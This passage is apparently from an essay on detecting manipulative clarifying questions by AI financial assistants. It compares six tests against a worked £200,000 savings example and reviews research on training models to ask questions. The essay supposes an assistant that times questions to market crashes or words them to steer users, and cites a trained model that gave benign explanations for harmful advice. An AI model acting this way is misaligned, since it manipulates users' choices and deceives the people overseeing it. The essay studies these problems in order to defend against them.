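A changed answer does not prove that the question was manipulative. If an AI plainly asks a user how much money she might need, she might say £8,000 for the roof. If the AI's opponent in the debate then reminds her of the £9,000 she promised her grandson, she would raise the figure to £17,000. The original question was safe, and the objection gave her a relevant fact. A designer should therefore treat a changed answer as a reason to check the question again, and keep the corrected figure.

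This test takes more of the user's time than rewording, because she has to read an argument as well as answer a question. The opponent can also manipulate her, as the critics in Kenton's debate experiment learned to do with their judge. And no matter how many objections she hears, there could be another she hasn't heard, which is the problem Kosoy identified.

### Telling the user why the assistant asked

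The remaining test is whether she still stands by her answer once she knows why the assistant asked that question, in those words, at that time. If the assistant told her it asked the plain question to learn how much money to keep within reach, she would have no reason to change her answer. But most people would want to reconsider their answer to the timed question if the assistant admitted that it had waited for prices to fall because more people agree to annuities on such days.

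This test addresses covert influence directly, and it is the only one of the six designed to reveal why the assistant asked its question when it did. But it requires a true explanation, which a trained system may not be able to give. The system might give a benign reason for a harmful question, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did for harmful advice. It may also have no plan to frighten anyone, since training could have favoured asking questions on bad days without the system representing a reason for doing so.

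A record of how the software selected the question would be more trustworthy than the assistant's own account. For the leading question, the record might show that the software compared 16 drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted reward. It might also show that the software predicted twice as many "shares" replies to this draft as to the neutral one, and that such replies give the assistant a higher reward. The woman could understand this without knowing how the model works internally. The record would be incomplete if training had already made nearly every draft leading, so developers would also need to compare the drafts with drafts from the model before that training.

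Some misleading questions would still pass this check. If a designer had chosen the question about missed growth only because it was clear, the honest reason would sound innocent, and the woman might stand by an answer that the wording had shifted. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always free people from it. And the assistant could ask for her endorsement in a leading way. She would soon tire of explanations after every question, so they are best kept for decisions that matter.

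### Comparing the six tests

The verdicts in this table are the author's analysis, not results from any of the papers. "Passes" means the assistant could rely on the answer under that test.

| Test | Plain question | Leading question | Timed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of questions | Passes | Fails if reviewers recognise it | Passes |
| Asking about an independently chosen action | Passes | Passes | Passes |
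| Random question on a random day | Passes, but seldom comes up | Passes if it is in the distribution | Fails, except by chance |
| Answer survives rewording | Passes | Fails for users whom the wording moves | Passes if repeated the same evening |
| Answer survives an objection | Passes, perhaps with a corrected figure | Usually fails if the wording moved the user | May pass |
| User endorses the answer after learning the reason | Passes | Fails if the reason is to steer the user | Fails if the explanation is honest |

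Decoupled approval doesn't rule out any of the three questions because it changes what training rewards and doesn't examine individual questions. It could still make the other tests easier to pass by giving the assistant less reason to look for ways around them.

None of the tests is enough alone, but an assistant doesn't need the same protection for every question. It could freely ask about facts, such as rent and repair bills, from an approved list. It could ask about attitudes, such as tolerance for risk, in two ways on randomly chosen days. Before an irreversible decision, it could do the same and also show the user an objection and the selection record. In a year with 30 questions about facts, 8 about attitudes and 2 about irreversible decisions, asking the last two kinds twice would raise the total from 40 to 50. The woman would also read two objections and two records. That seems a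 reasonable burden for someone with £200,000 at stake, though these steps wouldn't protect her from a fear that lasted all year.

### How assistants learn to ask clarifying questions

Researchers now train language models to ask questions when a request is unclear. Many use the expected value of information, which is how much an answer should improve the assistant's decision. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model suggests several questions. The method scores each one by the expected value of acting after the user replies, minus penalties for asking and answering, and picks the best.

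Suppose the savings assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to be cautious or bold. On the scores used earlier, bonds score 64 if she is cautious and 48 if she is bold. Shares score 36 if she is cautious and 72 if she is bold. Without asking, the assistant expects 56 from bonds and 54 from shares, so it buys bonds. Suppose it can first ask a question that 80% of bold users answer with "shares" and 80% of cautious users answer with "bonds". If it then buys whichever she names, it expects 62.8 on average, so the question adds 6.8 points before any penalty for asking.

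As in Dialogic RL, an assistant that knows how people respond to a leading question has no reason to ask it. But suppose the assistant assumes the usual 80% accuracy when 90% of both groups answer "shares". It still values the question at 6.8 points, but acting on the replies yields only 54.2 points on average, 1.8 fewer than the woman would expect if it hadn't asked.

Several recent methods use reinforcement learning to reward individual questions or whole conversations:

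- *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) hides some of the relevant information and rewards a question if the answer reveals any of it.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) samples several questions, gets replies from a simulated user, and favours the questions that bring the most information.
- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the accuracy of the final answer and adds a measure of the information gained from each clarifying question. It uses a separate frozen model for this measure, so the standard doesn't drift during training.
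- *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards how well the finished result serves the user's original intent, and trains against both patient and impatient simulated users.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) penalizes taking up the user's time. Its reward for a whole conversation is F₁ − λL, where F₁ measures how well the conversation covers the needed information, L is its length in turns and λ is the penalty per turn. The method also scores each question by what it reveals immediately and by how well conversations tend to go afterwards.

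*CLEAT* (2026) measures the value of asking about a particular subject, such as a travel budget, as the difference between what happens when an agent asks and what happens when it carries on by itself. The method deliberately separates the choice of subject from the wording. The neutral and leading questions about risk have the same subject, so the part of the system that decides whether to ask doesn't distinguish between them.

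One reason for rewarding questions directly is that agents may otherwise stop asking good ones. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to question simulated patients and choose the right diagnosis, rewarding only the final answer. The models scored higher after training but relied less on what the patients told them. Replacing every reply with "Unknown" lowered the score by 10.75 points before training but by only 5.5 points afterwards. A model that uses replies badly gains little from asking informative questions, so it doesn't learn to ask them, and without informative replies it gets little practice in using them. Giving credit to questions that draw out new evidence improved results by up to 60%.

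These rewards measure how much information a reply adds, how good the final result is and how much time the conversation takes. None of them measures whether a question changed what the user wanted. The concern for impatient users comes closest, but impatience only affects how many questions people will put up with. Companies may use other objectives that they haven't published.

Adding a penalty for influence to these training setups might achieve very little, because many of the simulated users have a fixed intent. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the simulator has direct access to that intent. If a simulated user is assigned a preference for bonds and reliably answers from it, she will say "bonds" however the assistant phrases the question. The penalty would then always be zero, so the assistant wouldn't learn to avoid leading questions. To teach it that, researchers would need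 simulated users whose answers change with the phrasing, as people's do.

### Measuring influence on real users

A developer could measure influence with a randomised experiment. One group of users would get the question under test and later a standard question about risk, while another group would get only the standard question. The influence of question q would be

I(q) = P("shares" | q asked first) − P("shares" | q not asked)

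About 40 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a true rise in "shares" answers from 30% to 60%. To detect a rise of 10.8 points, which is how much misleading questions on a form increased false memories, the developer would need about 300 in each group. Many companies could easily run a test of that size.

But penalising every effect would also punish the assistant for reminding the woman about the roof, which changes her answer for a good reason. The comparison group should therefore receive the same facts in plain words. To test the question about missed growth, the developer would tell that group that shares have usually grown faster than bank savings. Any remaining difference between the groups would come from the wording. For the reminder about the roof, both groups would learn about the repair, so the difference should be close to zero. The developer could use this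 difference to measure manipulation as defined at the outset.

The timed question needs a different comparison, because everyone who hears it on the day of a crash has seen the news. The developer would also have to assign the day at random and wait for prices to fall.
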